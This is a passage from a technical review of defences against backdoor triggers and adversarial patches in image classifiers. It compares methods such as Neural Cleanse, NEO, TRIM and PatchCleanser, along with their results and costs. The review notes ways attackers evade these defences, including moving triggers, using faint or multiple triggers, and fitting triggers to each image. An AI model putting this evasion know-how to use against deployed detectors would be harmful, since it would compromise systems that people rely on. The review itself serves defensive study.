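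The area term serves the same purpose as SentiNet's noise control, which is to stop a large ordinary object from passing as a trigger. But its strength depends on the size of the image. On the 160-pixel image, no rectangle covering more than about 28% of it can have positive fitness. At 224 pixels the limit is about 20%, so the filter would let through any larger trigger unless some smaller part of it also worked. On a 32-pixel road sign the term can't exceed 1,024 points, so even a rectangle the size of the whole image can have positive fitness. A rectangle covering half of a clean sign loses only 256 points and might gain several hundred by converting the images it is pasted onto. The results show no such false alarms, perhaps because the heatmap confines the search to a small area.

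Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on three models. The road-sign network's trigger was a yellow square of 2 by 2 pixels. The VGG-16 face network's trigger was a larger square computed from the model itself, and the MobileNet face network's was a round British flag, 40 pixels across, placed at random.

| Model | Attack success after the filter | After Februus | After Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy, undefended | With the filter | With Februus |
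|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 77.02 |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 0 | 92.83 | 7.63 | 95.52 | 94.77 | 89.59 |
| Faces, MobileNet | 0.72 | 3.48 | 6.49 | 93.30 | 93.10 | 75.56 |

On VGG-16, Februus failed to stop most attacks because its heatmap covered only part of the large square trigger. The filter uses the same kind of heatmap but stopped every attack, probably because its paste test, like SentiNet's, can work with part of a trigger. Februus also lost 23 points of clean accuracy on road signs here, compared with 1.65 points in Doan and colleagues' test.

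The next table gives the attack success rate when Zhou and colleagues pasted two or three triggers onto each face, and when they trained a new model with triggers whose height and width varied between 10 and 50 pixels.

| Defence | Two triggers | Three triggers | Random size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary filter | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| STRIP | 0.90 | 0.30 | 15.66 |
| Neural Cleanse | 20.98 | 41.17 | 12.75 |
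| Februus | 28.50 | 50.90 | 20.80 |

Extra triggers hurt Februus because it has to remove all of them, whereas the filter only has to find one. When there are two flags, covering one doesn't change the prediction, so `flag` is 0, but pasting that flag onto other images still changes their predictions, and the fitness stays around 900. The random sizes are a milder test than they sound because a 50-pixel square covers less than 10% of these images.

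### Repairing the model with the extracted trigger

Once the filter has caught a triggered image, the defender has a cut-out of the attacker's trigger. Zhou and colleagues pasted it onto two clean images per class, labelled them correctly and trained the model for three more epochs. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Attack success fell to 0 on all three models, and clean accuracy on MobileNet rose from 93.30% to 96.22%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that removing the backdoor restored the model's performance, but training on another thousand or so correctly labelled faces may have also helped.

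They also tried two repairs that take less computation and alter only the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using a mean and variance recorded during training. One retrains the parameters of these layers. The other passes the stamped images through the network to record new means and variances, which needs no labels. With one image per class, the second repair left attack success at 0.26% and 0.02% on the two networks that have such layers. An epoch took between 0.05 and 2.5 seconds, depending on the network and the repair.

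Both repairs also worked against blended, warped and image-specific triggers, but Zhou and colleagues made the triggered images for those tests themselves, so the tests did not test whether the filter could find such triggers.

### One trigger per class or one region per image

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, also search for a small mask, but they examine the model before any triggered image arrives. For each class t, they look for one mask m and one pattern Δ that turn many clean images into t:

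minimise ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ)) + λ · ‖m‖₁ over the clean images x

The loss ℓ is small when the model predicts t. Here the mask marks the pixels that the pattern overwrites. The search adjusts λ so that the pattern makes the model predict t for more than 99% of the images. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller pattern than the others.

To decide whether a class's mask is much smaller than the others, Wang and colleagues compute an index by dividing the mask size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. They flag small masks with an index above 2. For example, if five classes need masks of size 60, 62, 58, 65 and 12, the median is 60, the distances are 0, 2, 2, 5 and 48, and their median is 2. The last class has an index of 48/2.97, or about 16. The index was above 3 for each of six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean versions.

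This search can reveal a backdoor that nobody has used yet and identify its target class, which examining clean inputs one at a time cannot do. But it requires a single pattern that works on nearly all images. Guo and colleagues note that methods of this kind assume a trigger that works from any source class. For a backdoor limited to certain classes, Wang and colleagues have to search every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. If the trigger differs from image to image, there is no common pattern to find.

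Large triggers are also a problem. On German traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, and it became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. Faint triggers can escape detection too. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adjusts the trigger's opacity, and its target class stayed below the threshold of 2 on all six datasets.

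Cognitive Distillation has none of these restrictions in principle, because it examines an image that already contains the trigger. Its results on the Dynamic and ISSBA attacks confirm this for triggers that vary between images. The evolutionary filter also examines one image at a time, but its paste test probably shares SentiNet's weakness against triggers that work on only one image or a few classes.

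The recovered patterns differ too, because Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's. On a face model with a trigger of 3,481 pixels, the recovered mask had a size of 311 and was in a different place. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that such a mismatch makes removal much less effective. Wang and colleagues saw this when they disabled 30% of the neurons in one layer, chosen by their response to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern then worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%. Retraining with the recovered pattern worked better, cutting the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%. A rectangle cut from a real attack image avoids most of the mismatch, but the defender has to wait for an attack to get one.

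### Clean images that depend on very few pixels

The alarm relies on clean images needing large masks, but some clean images need only small ones, as in the tennis ball example that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss. Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this in CelebA. They trained a classifier for each of 40 facial attributes without planting a trigger. For each classifier, they took the 0.5% of training images with the smallest masks and checked which attributes were unusually common among them.

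An attribute's score is its share among the images with the smallest masks minus its share among all images, divided by the larger of the overall share and one minus that share. For example, if 15% of all photographs showed blond hair and 95% of those with the smallest masks did, the score would be 0.80/0.85 = 0.94. For the gender classifier, the two highest-scoring attributes were blond hair and heavy make-up. The model apparently classifies some of these faces from a small cue and ignores the rest of the image, as a backdoored model does when the trigger is a sticker.

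A defender who screens a face-recognition door this way might therefore keep rejecting the same innocent people. The false alarms are useful to whoever trained the model because they point to a bias worth fixing, but the visitors are still turned away. Pasting the region onto other faces wouldn't necessarily clear these people either, because a cue that strong could change other predictions too.

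Neural Cleanse has the same problem with whole classes. On a model that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the infected class and 23 classes with no backdoor. Wang and colleagues argue that these classes really are easier to reach with a small pattern, so flagging them is useful.

### What the search costs

Cognitive Distillation takes 100 steps for each image, each with a forward and a backward pass. The defender can process many images in parallel, but the steps for each image have to run in order because each one starts from the previous step's mask. Each step would have to take under a millisecond for the method to finish within the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues cite for a self-driving car.

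The evolutionary filter classifies 11 images, the covered input and ten pasted images, to compute each fitness value. With 40 rectangles, it makes 440 classifications per generation. The shortest possible search, about 11 generations, needs roughly 5,000 classifications, and one that runs to the limit needs about 44,000. SentiNet needs about 600. Using fewer rectangles saves time but misses triggers. With 10 instead of 40, attack success on the road-sign model rose from 0 to 15.49%.

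Neural Cleanse does its heavy computation only once per model. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for a model that distinguishes 1,283 people, and a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours. A search that took one second per image would take the same 5.2 hours for about 19,000 images.

A building owner could run a per-image search overnight on the faces recorded that day. This wouldn't stop the first intruder, but it would reveal the backdoor by morning and supply the trigger needed to repair the model.

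## Can a trigger be found and removed using only the model's predictions?

Grad-CAM uses a network's internal values. A company that buys face recognition as a cloud service can't see those values, because it sends an image and gets back only a label.

SentiNet and Februus need the model's activations and gradients only to find the suspect region. SentiNet's transplant test and Februus's second classification use just its predictions. A defender who can see only predictions can look for the region by covering or repainting part of the image and classifying it again. If a sticker makes the model label a stop sign "speed limit", hiding the sticker should change the label to "stop", while hiding a piece of sky should not change it.

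When the model returns only a label, the defender can't tell whether the search is getting close to the trigger. The label stays at "speed limit" until the block hides enough of the sticker, then changes. A 20×20 block has 42,025 possible positions on a 224×224 image, so the defender needs a way to try far fewer.

### A cover block in the image's main colour

In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) present NEO, a system that looks for the trigger at random positions in the image. They assume that the trigger fits inside a small square and sits in the same place in every attacked image.

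1. NEO sorts the image's pixels into three groups by colour and takes the average colour of the largest group.
2. It places a block of that colour at up to 400 random positions and notes the positions where the label changes.
3. For each of those positions, it copies the pixels under the block and pastes them at the same position onto clean images of the class that the model now predicts. If most of these images change to the original label, NEO treats the pixels as a trigger.
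4. It then stops searching. In every later image it covers that one position, and it repeats the paste test whenever the label changes.

The block's colour matters because a yellow block over a yellow sticker would leave the backdoor active. A small trigger is unlikely to have the same colour as most of the image. Udeshi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 random positions on average to cover a trigger almost completely. If they are right, 400 attempts would fail to do so about 2% of the time.

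The paste test resembles SentiNet's but has no noise control. Udeshi and colleagues instead set the threshold by pasting random pieces of clean images onto 1,000 other images and measuring how often the label changes. The threshold was 0.9 for handwritten digits, 0.8 for road signs and 0.475 for faces.

For each of three backdoored models, NEO was run on a mix of 50 triggered and 450 clean images, with and without the paste test, and the images it flagged were counted.

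| Model | Triggered images flagged, cover only | Clean images flagged, cover only | Triggered images flagged, with paste test | Clean images flagged, with paste test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 40 | 15 | 38 | 8 |
| Faces | 43 | 39 | 43 | 0 |
| MNIST digits | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

On faces, covering a random spot changed the label of 39 clean photographs, nearly as many as the real attacks that NEO caught. Pasting the covered pixels onto other faces ruled out a trigger in all 39. A label change after covering part of an image is therefore weak evidence of a trigger by itself.

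Covering the trigger also repairs the prediction fairly well. The face model recognised 74.9% of clean photographs, 6.4% of triggered ones, and 73.6% of triggered ones after NEO. Recovery was weaker for road signs, where the detector correctly labelled 504 of 547 clean stop signs, 30 once they carried a yellow square, and 406 after NEO. Of the 98 signs not recovered, about half were labelled as speed limits. Most of the others got no prediction, because the yellow square also made the detector overlook some signs, and NEO recovered none of those.

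Udeshi and colleagues report that NEO takes as little as 4.4 milliseconds per image, but that figure is for MNIST when a triggered image arrives early in the stream. For road signs, 500 images took between 1.9 and 9.2 hours, depending on how late the first triggered image came, because NEO runs the full search on every image until it finds a triggered one. They reply that an attacker will want to use the backdoor soon, but if a customer's model had no backdoor, NEO would search every image for as long as the service ran.

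Settling on one position also lets an attacker evade the block by putting the sticker on a different part of the next sign. NEO caught at least 88% of attacks with two different triggers, but the description of that test gives the triggers' shapes and not their positions.

NEO may handle a backdoor that works only on certain classes better than SentiNet. After covering part of an image with a block, NEO pastes the covered pixels onto other images of the newly predicted class. If the trigger turns only automobiles into horses, covering it changes the prediction to "automobile", and NEO pastes the pixels onto automobiles, where they work. A version that used test images from all classes missed this attack, while the revised version caught 91 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and all 100 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 trigger was meant to work only on certain classes but also worked on 47% of images from other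 classes. NEO also caught 86 of 100 CIFAR-10 attacks with a half-transparent trigger.

The paste test requires labelled clean images from every class, which a customer of a cloud service may not have.

### Repainting three quarters of the image

Sun and colleagues use only the label the model returns and need no clean images. They replace the plain block with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. It divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of square patches and can usually restore the gist when 75% of them are hidden. A sticker has little to do with the rest of the picture, so the restoration is unlikely to contain it. Using patches also reduces the search from tens of thousands of positions to 196.

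The method hides a random 75% of the patches, restores them and runs the model to get a label. It does this 25 times, then gives every patch two scores.

The image score compares the original with the restorations, using the structural similarity index. For two small windows x and y, the index is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. The image score is 1 minus the index, so it is high where the restoration looks different from the original, as it should over a sticker.

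The label score of a patch is the share of the 25 trials in which the patch was hidden and the label changed. Suppose the trigger lies in a single patch and the label changes whenever a mask hides it. Masks hide each patch in about 75% of trials, so the trigger patch scores about 0.75. A harmless patch scores about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, because a mask hides both it and the trigger in about that share of trials. The gap is narrow, and with 25 trials both scores are quite noisy.

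A refinement stage widens the gap between the scores of trigger and harmless patches. It takes the highest-scoring patches, hides half of them, restores the image and checks the label. If the label changes, the hidden half gains 0.05 and the other half loses 0.05. If the label stays the same, the scores move the other way. The trigger patch gains in both cases, because the label changes when it is hidden and stays the same when it is visible. After ten rounds its label score has risen from 0.75 to 1.25, while a harmless patch gains and loses about equally often. Patches next to those already chosen are more likely to be hidden, because triggers tend to be connected.

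Finally, the method averages the two scores, repaints the patches that score above each of several thresholds, blends the results and classifies the blend. It raises the thresholds if more than a quarter of the image would otherwise be repainted. By this count, an image needs about 47 classifications, compared with about 600 for SentiNet.

This works well against patch triggers on small images. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, attack success fell from 99.0% to 0.7%. DiffPure, which adds a little noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model (a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step), left attack success at about 16%. Accuracy on clean images is less reassuring when the images are larger and there are more classes. The figures below are percentages, and the two autoencoders differ in size.

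| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, smaller autoencoder | Clean accuracy, larger autoencoder | Accuracy on triggered images, larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| German road signs | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 79.9 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

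Sun and colleagues say that the method purifies triggered images without compromising clean ones, which holds for the first two rows. On 100 ImageNet classes, the larger autoencoder lowers clean accuracy by nearly 13 points. A model with no backdoor loses just as much (82.7% to 69.8%), so the defense also hurts customers of an honest provider. This is partly because restorations of detailed photographs differ from the originals everywhere, which raises the image score of patches without a trigger. In the last two rows, the model classifies repaired triggered images more accurately than repaired clean ones, as it did on road signs with Februus, presumably for the same reason.

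White-box access didn't guarantee a better result in Sun and colleagues' tests. Februus, using the repair network that Doan and colleagues released, cut clean accuracy on a ResNet-50 face model from 95.5% to 65.5%, even though Sun and colleagues chose its best threshold for each attack. They had replaced Grad-CAM with two newer variants because Grad-CAM didn't work well on deeper networks. Against triggers that differ from image to image, Februus left at least 35.9% of attacks working on CIFAR-10, while the masked autoencoder left 10.5%. But on German road signs, the better version of Februus left 12.2% and the masked autoencoder left 21.4%.

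The "blended" trigger that Sun and colleagues test is a block of 15 by 15 random pixels in the lower right corner, covering less than half a per cent of the image, so its name is easy to misread. On ten ImageNet classes, 4.8% of these attacks still worked after ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks the picture and pads it back to size, compared with 14.3% for the larger autoencoder. Sun and colleagues state that they address only local triggers, and suggest transforming the whole image first if the trigger covers all of it.

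### Testing one region at a time

TRIM, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's system, divides an image along the edges of its contents rather than into a grid of square patches. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines the separate things in an image without being told what they are. As with Sun and colleagues' method, the defender needs no clean images and no access to the weights of the model being defended.

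1. The segmentation model receives a regular grid of points and returns a mask for whatever lies at each one. TRIM drops very small masks and merges those that overlap heavily. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so TRIM enlarges them to 224 first.
2. TRIM discards every region larger than 25% of the image, on the grounds that it is probably the main object or the background.
3. A separate, publicly available network turns each remaining region into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance.
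4. TRIM compares the list with those of regions from earlier images. If the similarity to a stored region exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses the old verdict and skips the next step.
5. It repaints the region, leaves the rest of the image alone and asks the model for a label. If the label differs from the original one, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Either way, it stores the verdict.
6. It joins the masks of all suspicious regions, repaints the original image once under the combined mask and returns the model's label for the result.

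One example is a photograph of a cassette player with a yellow square in the corner, which the model labels "tench", a fish. TRIM repaints the player's door, a red piece, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and other objects in turn, and the label remains "tench". When it repaints the yellow square, the label becomes "cassette player".

TRIM repaints large photographs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can fill a hole to suit its surroundings. For small images it uses the kind of classical OpenCV routine that Do and colleagues used when they tested Februus. The classical routine presumably needs an accurate mask, because if the mask misses the rim of a sticker, the routine would draw the sticker's colour back into the hole.

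Other recent work also analyses images by region. In *A Unified Framework for Backdoor Trigger Segmentation*, Xue, Qian and Xu (2026) aim to mark out triggers of many kinds. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite this paper and argue that earlier methods locate triggers or repair images without checking which regions cause the backdoored prediction. They present step 5 as TRIM's addition, but NEO had already made much the same check with a coloured block.

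### TRIM's results

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for a ResNet-50 classifier. The TRIM figures are averages over five runs. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, TRIM | ImageNet-10, undefended | ImageNet-10, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.17 | 3.30 | 96.03 | 5.98 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 6.13 | 99.97 | 6.12 |
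| Physical | 99.99 | 4.70 | 88.64 | 5.18 |
| Label-consistent | 99.01 | 1.16 | 97.16 | 2.10 |
| Dynamic | 93.53 | 3.56 | 10.46 | 5.90 |
| Average | 97.94 | 3.77 | 78.45 | 5.06 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.58% to 76.81% on ImageNet-10.

The dynamic attack hardly worked on ImageNet-10 even without a defence, so that row can't be used to judge any defence. Including it doesn't make TRIM look better, though. With the row left out, TRIM lowers the average attack success rate on ImageNet-10 from 95.45% to 4.85%.

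The blended row matters more because the paper, according to its title, goes beyond small patches. In most papers a blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, but the caption of the results table gives a trigger size of 3 by 3 pixels, with no exception for the blended attack. If the caption is right, the blended trigger TRIM was tested on was a semi-transparent patch. A pattern over the whole image would have no outline for the segmentation model to follow, so TRIM could remove it only if the backdoored model relied on the part of it inside some small region.

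The caption is also hard to reconcile with the ImageNet-10 results. A 3 by 3 trigger on an image 256 pixels wide covers 9 pixels, but the smallest region that TRIM keeps in its sensitivity tests has 32. Either the ImageNet-10 triggers were larger than stated, or TRIM caught them as part of a bigger region. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem if the trigger was added before the images were enlarged, because enlarging them from 32 to 224 pixels wide makes a 3-pixel-wide trigger 21 pixels wide.

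Some of the clean accuracy figures are also odd. When the trigger on CIFAR-10 grew from 3 to 7 pixels, the undefended BadNets model's clean accuracy fell from 91.29% to 82.31%, but with TRIM it barely changed, from 87.22% to 87.20%. With the 7-pixel trigger, TRIM therefore raised clean accuracy by about five points. Repainting parts of clean images should rarely turn wrong answers into right ones, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain the gain. The attack success rates for the larger triggers averaged 1.07%.

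TRIM checks whether the label changes when a region is removed, so unlike SentiNet's test, it doesn't depend on a single target class. If an attacker maps every class to its own wrong class, pasting the trigger region onto a hundred images from mixed classes would produce many different labels. SentiNet would score the region low because it counts only the suspect class. Against such attacks, TRIM reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 88.07% to 4.56%.

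Triggers that a generator fits to each image were the hardest to remove. TRIM reduced their attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.12% to 16.34%, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge as a limitation. These patterns rarely match anything in the store of earlier verdicts, and they are harder to isolate as single regions. The masked autoencoder reduced the success of the same kind of attack from 98.4% to 10.5%, but on a smaller network, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

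TRIM's main comparisons are with ShrinkPad, with ZIP, which transforms the whole image, and with FLARE. On CIFAR-10 these left average attack success at 8.82%, 35.23% and 18.62%, respectively. FLARE's title describes it as a method for purifying datasets, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain how they adapted it to single images. Leaving out SentiNet and Februus is defensible because they need white-box access. The comparisons also omit the closest rivals, NEO and the masked autoencoder, which both use only the model's predictions and look for a local trigger.

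There is also no test against an adaptive attacker in the main experiments or the appendix. NEO's tests with transparent, multiple and class-specific triggers are modest, but they at least include some of the tactics an attacker might use.

### Several triggers and a memory for regions

TRIM's region test probably fails when an image contains two triggers with the same target class, because after one is repainted, the other still produces the same label. Zhou and colleagues' evolutionary filter catches such images with its paste test, which TRIM lacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy concede that triggers can hide one another in an image unlike any TRIM has processed before.

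Even so, they report that attack success with two triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. This may be because the triggers had different targets, as in one of their illustrations, where one patch turns a speed limit of 30 into 50 and another turns it into 80. Removing the stronger patch then changes the label from one wrong speed to another, which is enough for TRIM to mark that patch. The stored verdicts may also have helped, because TRIM does not need to retest a trigger that it has already caught alone in an earlier image.

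The store mainly saves time. After 1,000 images, only 10.23% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on ImageNet-10 still needed repainting and a query. But it can spread mistakes. If TRIM wrongly marks a dog's ear in one photograph, it will repaint every sufficiently similar ear in later images without querying the model again.

Lowering the similarity threshold reduces clean accuracy because looser matching causes more innocent regions to be labelled as triggers. In a sensitivity test on a subset of ImageNet-10, clean accuracy was 73.1% with the threshold at 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90, 46.2% at 0.85 and 24.9% at 0.80. The undefended model scored 79.1%.

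### What a query-only defence costs in time

Each Stable Diffusion repainting takes 5.87 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, while the classical routine takes about 0.02 seconds. The full segmentation model adds 0.53 seconds per image, and MobileSAM, a lighter version, adds 0.022. Each query to the ResNet-50 classifier takes 0.04 seconds.

An ImageNet-10 photograph has about 51 regions under the 25% limit. Repainting them one after another with Stable Diffusion would take about five minutes. Even when three quarters of the verdicts come from the store, repainting the remaining 14 regions would take more than 80 seconds. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list about 7 seconds of repainting per image, enough for little more than one diffusion run. Perhaps TRIM tested the regions with a faster method and used Stable Diffusion only for the final repair, but they describe using Stable Diffusion for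 both.

With MobileSAM and the classical routine, processing 51 regions one at a time would take about 4 seconds, with each region needing 0.02 seconds to summarise, 0.02 to repaint and 0.04 for the query. Processing them in parallel would be faster if the model's provider accepts many queries at once and the customer is willing to pay for them. A door with face recognition could work with a 4-second delay, but a car with a 100-millisecond limit would need nearly every region to come from the store.

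### When removing the object also changes the label

Removing a distant bird from a clean photograph can change the model's predicted label, just as removing a trigger can, so the labels alone don't show whether the removed region was a trigger.

Only the 25% size limit keeps TRIM from removing real objects, and it assumes that objects are large and triggers small. The bird covers 3% of its photograph, so TRIM tests it by repainting it as sky, and marks it as suspicious because the label changes. If nothing else is suspicious, the final repair removes the bird again, and TRIM returns a wrong label for an image that the model had classified correctly. TRIM's loss of clean accuracy is therefore a rough measure of how often a small region decides the prediction on a clean image. The loss was about six points on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet-10.

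The sensitivity test shows what happens when the protection weakens. The trigger was a patch 24 pixels wide, and all figures are percentages.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 79.1 | 90.7 |
| 0.15 | 78.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.35 | 62.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.50 | 38.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.75 | 37.4 | 12.4 |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call this setting the segmentation ratio and describe it as the proportion of candidate regions that TRIM purifies. It seems more likely to be a limit on region size, because raising it from 0.15 to 0.75 adds only about five regions per image. If so, purifying those few large regions lowers clean accuracy by 41 points, presumably because they contain the object.

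The default of 0.25 lies on the steep part of this slope. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose it in another experiment, which measured attack success and visible artefacts on clean images but not clean accuracy. Only 1% to 2% of clean ImageNet-10 images had artefacts near that setting, but this measure misses cases where repainting replaces a bird with sky and leaves no visible artefact.

Road signs are difficult for the opposite reason. The sign is large enough to exceed the size limit, but the digit that distinguishes a speed limit of 30 from one of 80 is a small region with clear edges. On German road signs, TRIM lowered clean accuracy by 1.25 points on the BadNets model, by 7.0 on the blended one and by 9.2 on the physical one, where the error rate rose from about 3% to about 12%.

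NEO's paste test is better at distinguishing small objects from triggers, for the same reason as SentiNet's. A customer with even a few labelled images per class could add this check to TRIM between steps 5 and 6. It would need some extra queries for each suspicious region, but would also keep wrong verdicts out of the store. It might still mistake strong natural cues, such as the tennis ball, for triggers.

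## Do the same defences work against adversarial patches?

SentiNet, Februus and the search methods all look for a small region that controls the prediction. An adversarial patch is also such a region, although it fools a model that nobody has tampered with. Defences that measure a region's effect on the prediction can therefore handle both threats. One of them, PatchCleanser, has a mathematical guarantee against patches, which should also hold for small triggers. Many other patch defences recognise a patch by its texture and may miss a trigger, because an attacker who controls the model can use an ordinary sticker as the trigger.

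### How a patch differs from a trigger

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, put a printed sticker on a table next to a banana. An untampered VGG-16 classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker worked because Brown and colleagues had computed its pixels to suit existing classifiers. Let A(p, x, l, r) be the image x with patch p pasted at location l after a transformation r, such as a rotation. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the search averages over all three, which amounts to finding the patch p that maximises

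E[log Pr(target class | A(p, x, l, r))]

Averaging over images makes the patch universal, and averaging over locations and transformations keeps it working when someone prints it and photographs it from a new angle.

A backdoor attacker needs access to the training or the weights, but can then use any pattern, because the model learns to react to it. A patch attacker doesn't need that access but has to find a pattern that the finished model already reacts to, and this pattern usually has to cover more of the image than a backdoor trigger does. The toaster patch covered about a quarter of each image when Chou and colleagues tested it, and it fooled the model on 338 of 400 images. Doan and colleagues' flower trigger covered a sixteenth of each CIFAR-10 image and worked every time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

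Appearance alone doesn't distinguish backdoor triggers from adversarial patches. The trigger on the trojaned face model was an optimised pattern that the attacker computed from chosen neurons. Conversely, *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) attacked untampered face-recognition models with ordinary stickers, searching for the best position and rotation angle instead of the best pixels.

The remedies differ too. A defender who finds a trigger can get a clean model from someone else, but that wouldn't help much against an adversarial patch, because an honestly trained replacement would have weaknesses of its own.

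### SentiNet's patch tests

Chou and colleagues pasted the toaster patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs and ran SentiNet on them, using 100 other photographs for the transplant test. They repeated this with two patches per image. They then filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it.

| Attack | Fooled the model | Detected by SentiNet | Benign inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
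| One patch | 338 of 400 images | 333 (98.5%) | 95.3% |
| Two patches | 369 of 400 images | 368 in the text, 99.2% in the table | 95.3% |
| Printed patch on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 90.2% of 610 frames |

The text and the table give slightly different results for the two-patch attack (368 of 369 is 99.7%, while 99.2% would be 366), but in both SentiNet caught nearly all the attacks. Grad-CAM marked the two patches as separate regions 97.4% of the time. This matters more for a system that has to remove both patches than for SentiNet, which needs to find only one.

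These results also show that a region covering a quarter of the picture isn't too large for SentiNet's noise control, at least on ImageNet.

The video test used one patch and one banana, and neighbouring frames look alike, so its 541 frames are much weaker evidence than 541 separate photographs would be. SentiNet missed about 34 patched frames and rejected about 60 benign ones. Chou and colleagues report that a majority vote over every ten frames was correct throughout both videos. A robot or a car with a camera could use such a vote, but it would have to wait for the frames.

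An attacker can also compute a patch for one particular photograph. The transplant test only detects patches that work across images, so it may miss this kind, and the detection rates above don't cover it.

*Jujutsu* (2021) combines the approaches of SentiNet and Februus. It transplants the suspect region onto another image and raises an alarm if the model gives both images the same label. A GAN then repaints the region in the original image. If the repainted image still gets the original label, the alarm was probably false. For example, the transplant test wrongly flags a clean photograph of a Chihuahua, and the second check can clear it.

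### Masking every possible position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) places large masks at fixed positions instead of looking for the patch. The positions are chosen so that at least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever it is.

The defender first estimates the largest patch he wants to resist. For a patch p pixels wide, an image n pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the distance s between positions and the width m of the mask are

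s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch that covers 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With six positions per side, s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so a 32-pixel patch that sticks out of it must start at pixel 33 or later, which is exactly where the second mask begins. In two dimensions this makes 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

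PatchCleanser then classifies the image as follows.

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one and add every mask to it in turn. If all 36 results keep that copy's label, return it.
3. If no copy passes step 2, return the most common label.

Suppose a small sticker makes the model label a stop sign "speed limit". Most masks miss the sticker, so the model labels most of the masked copies "speed limit", but it labels the copy whose mask hides the whole sticker "stop". A second mask shouldn't change that label, because none of the sticker is left in the copy, so PatchCleanser returns "stop". The model might label another copy "warning" because its mask hides part of the octagon and only half the sticker. When a second mask hides the whole sticker, the label changes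 to "stop", so PatchCleanser discards the "warning" copy.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns the true label if the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

- Step 1 can't return it, because the mask that hides the patch produces the true label and breaks the agreement.
- Step 2 can't return it, because one of the second masks hides the patch and again produces the true label.
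- Step 3 can't return it either. If the most common label is wrong, the copy with the patch hidden disagrees with it, keeps the true label under every second mask, and passes step 2.

A defender can check the condition on labelled clean images without running any attack. The share of images that meet it, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The bound holds for any patch content and position, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence completely. Certified accuracy describes the test set as a whole, so the defender can't tell whether a particular new image would meet the condition.

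With a vision transformer on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. On ten easy classes, it was 96.4%. On all 1,000 classes, it fell to 46.1% when the patch was 64 pixels wide and 20.5% when it was 112 pixels wide. Two patches of 1% each were harder to defend against than one of 2% (45.8% certified accuracy compared with 63.2%, on a sample of 500 images), because the defender needs every combination of two masks.

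The classifications took 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer masks cuts this to 79 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds that Doan and colleagues allow for a car, but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%.

### Does the guarantee hold for a backdoored model?

Xiang and colleagues prove their theorem for test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes the image but not the model. Extending it to backdoors is therefore an inference from their proof, and their main evaluation doesn't include a backdoored model.

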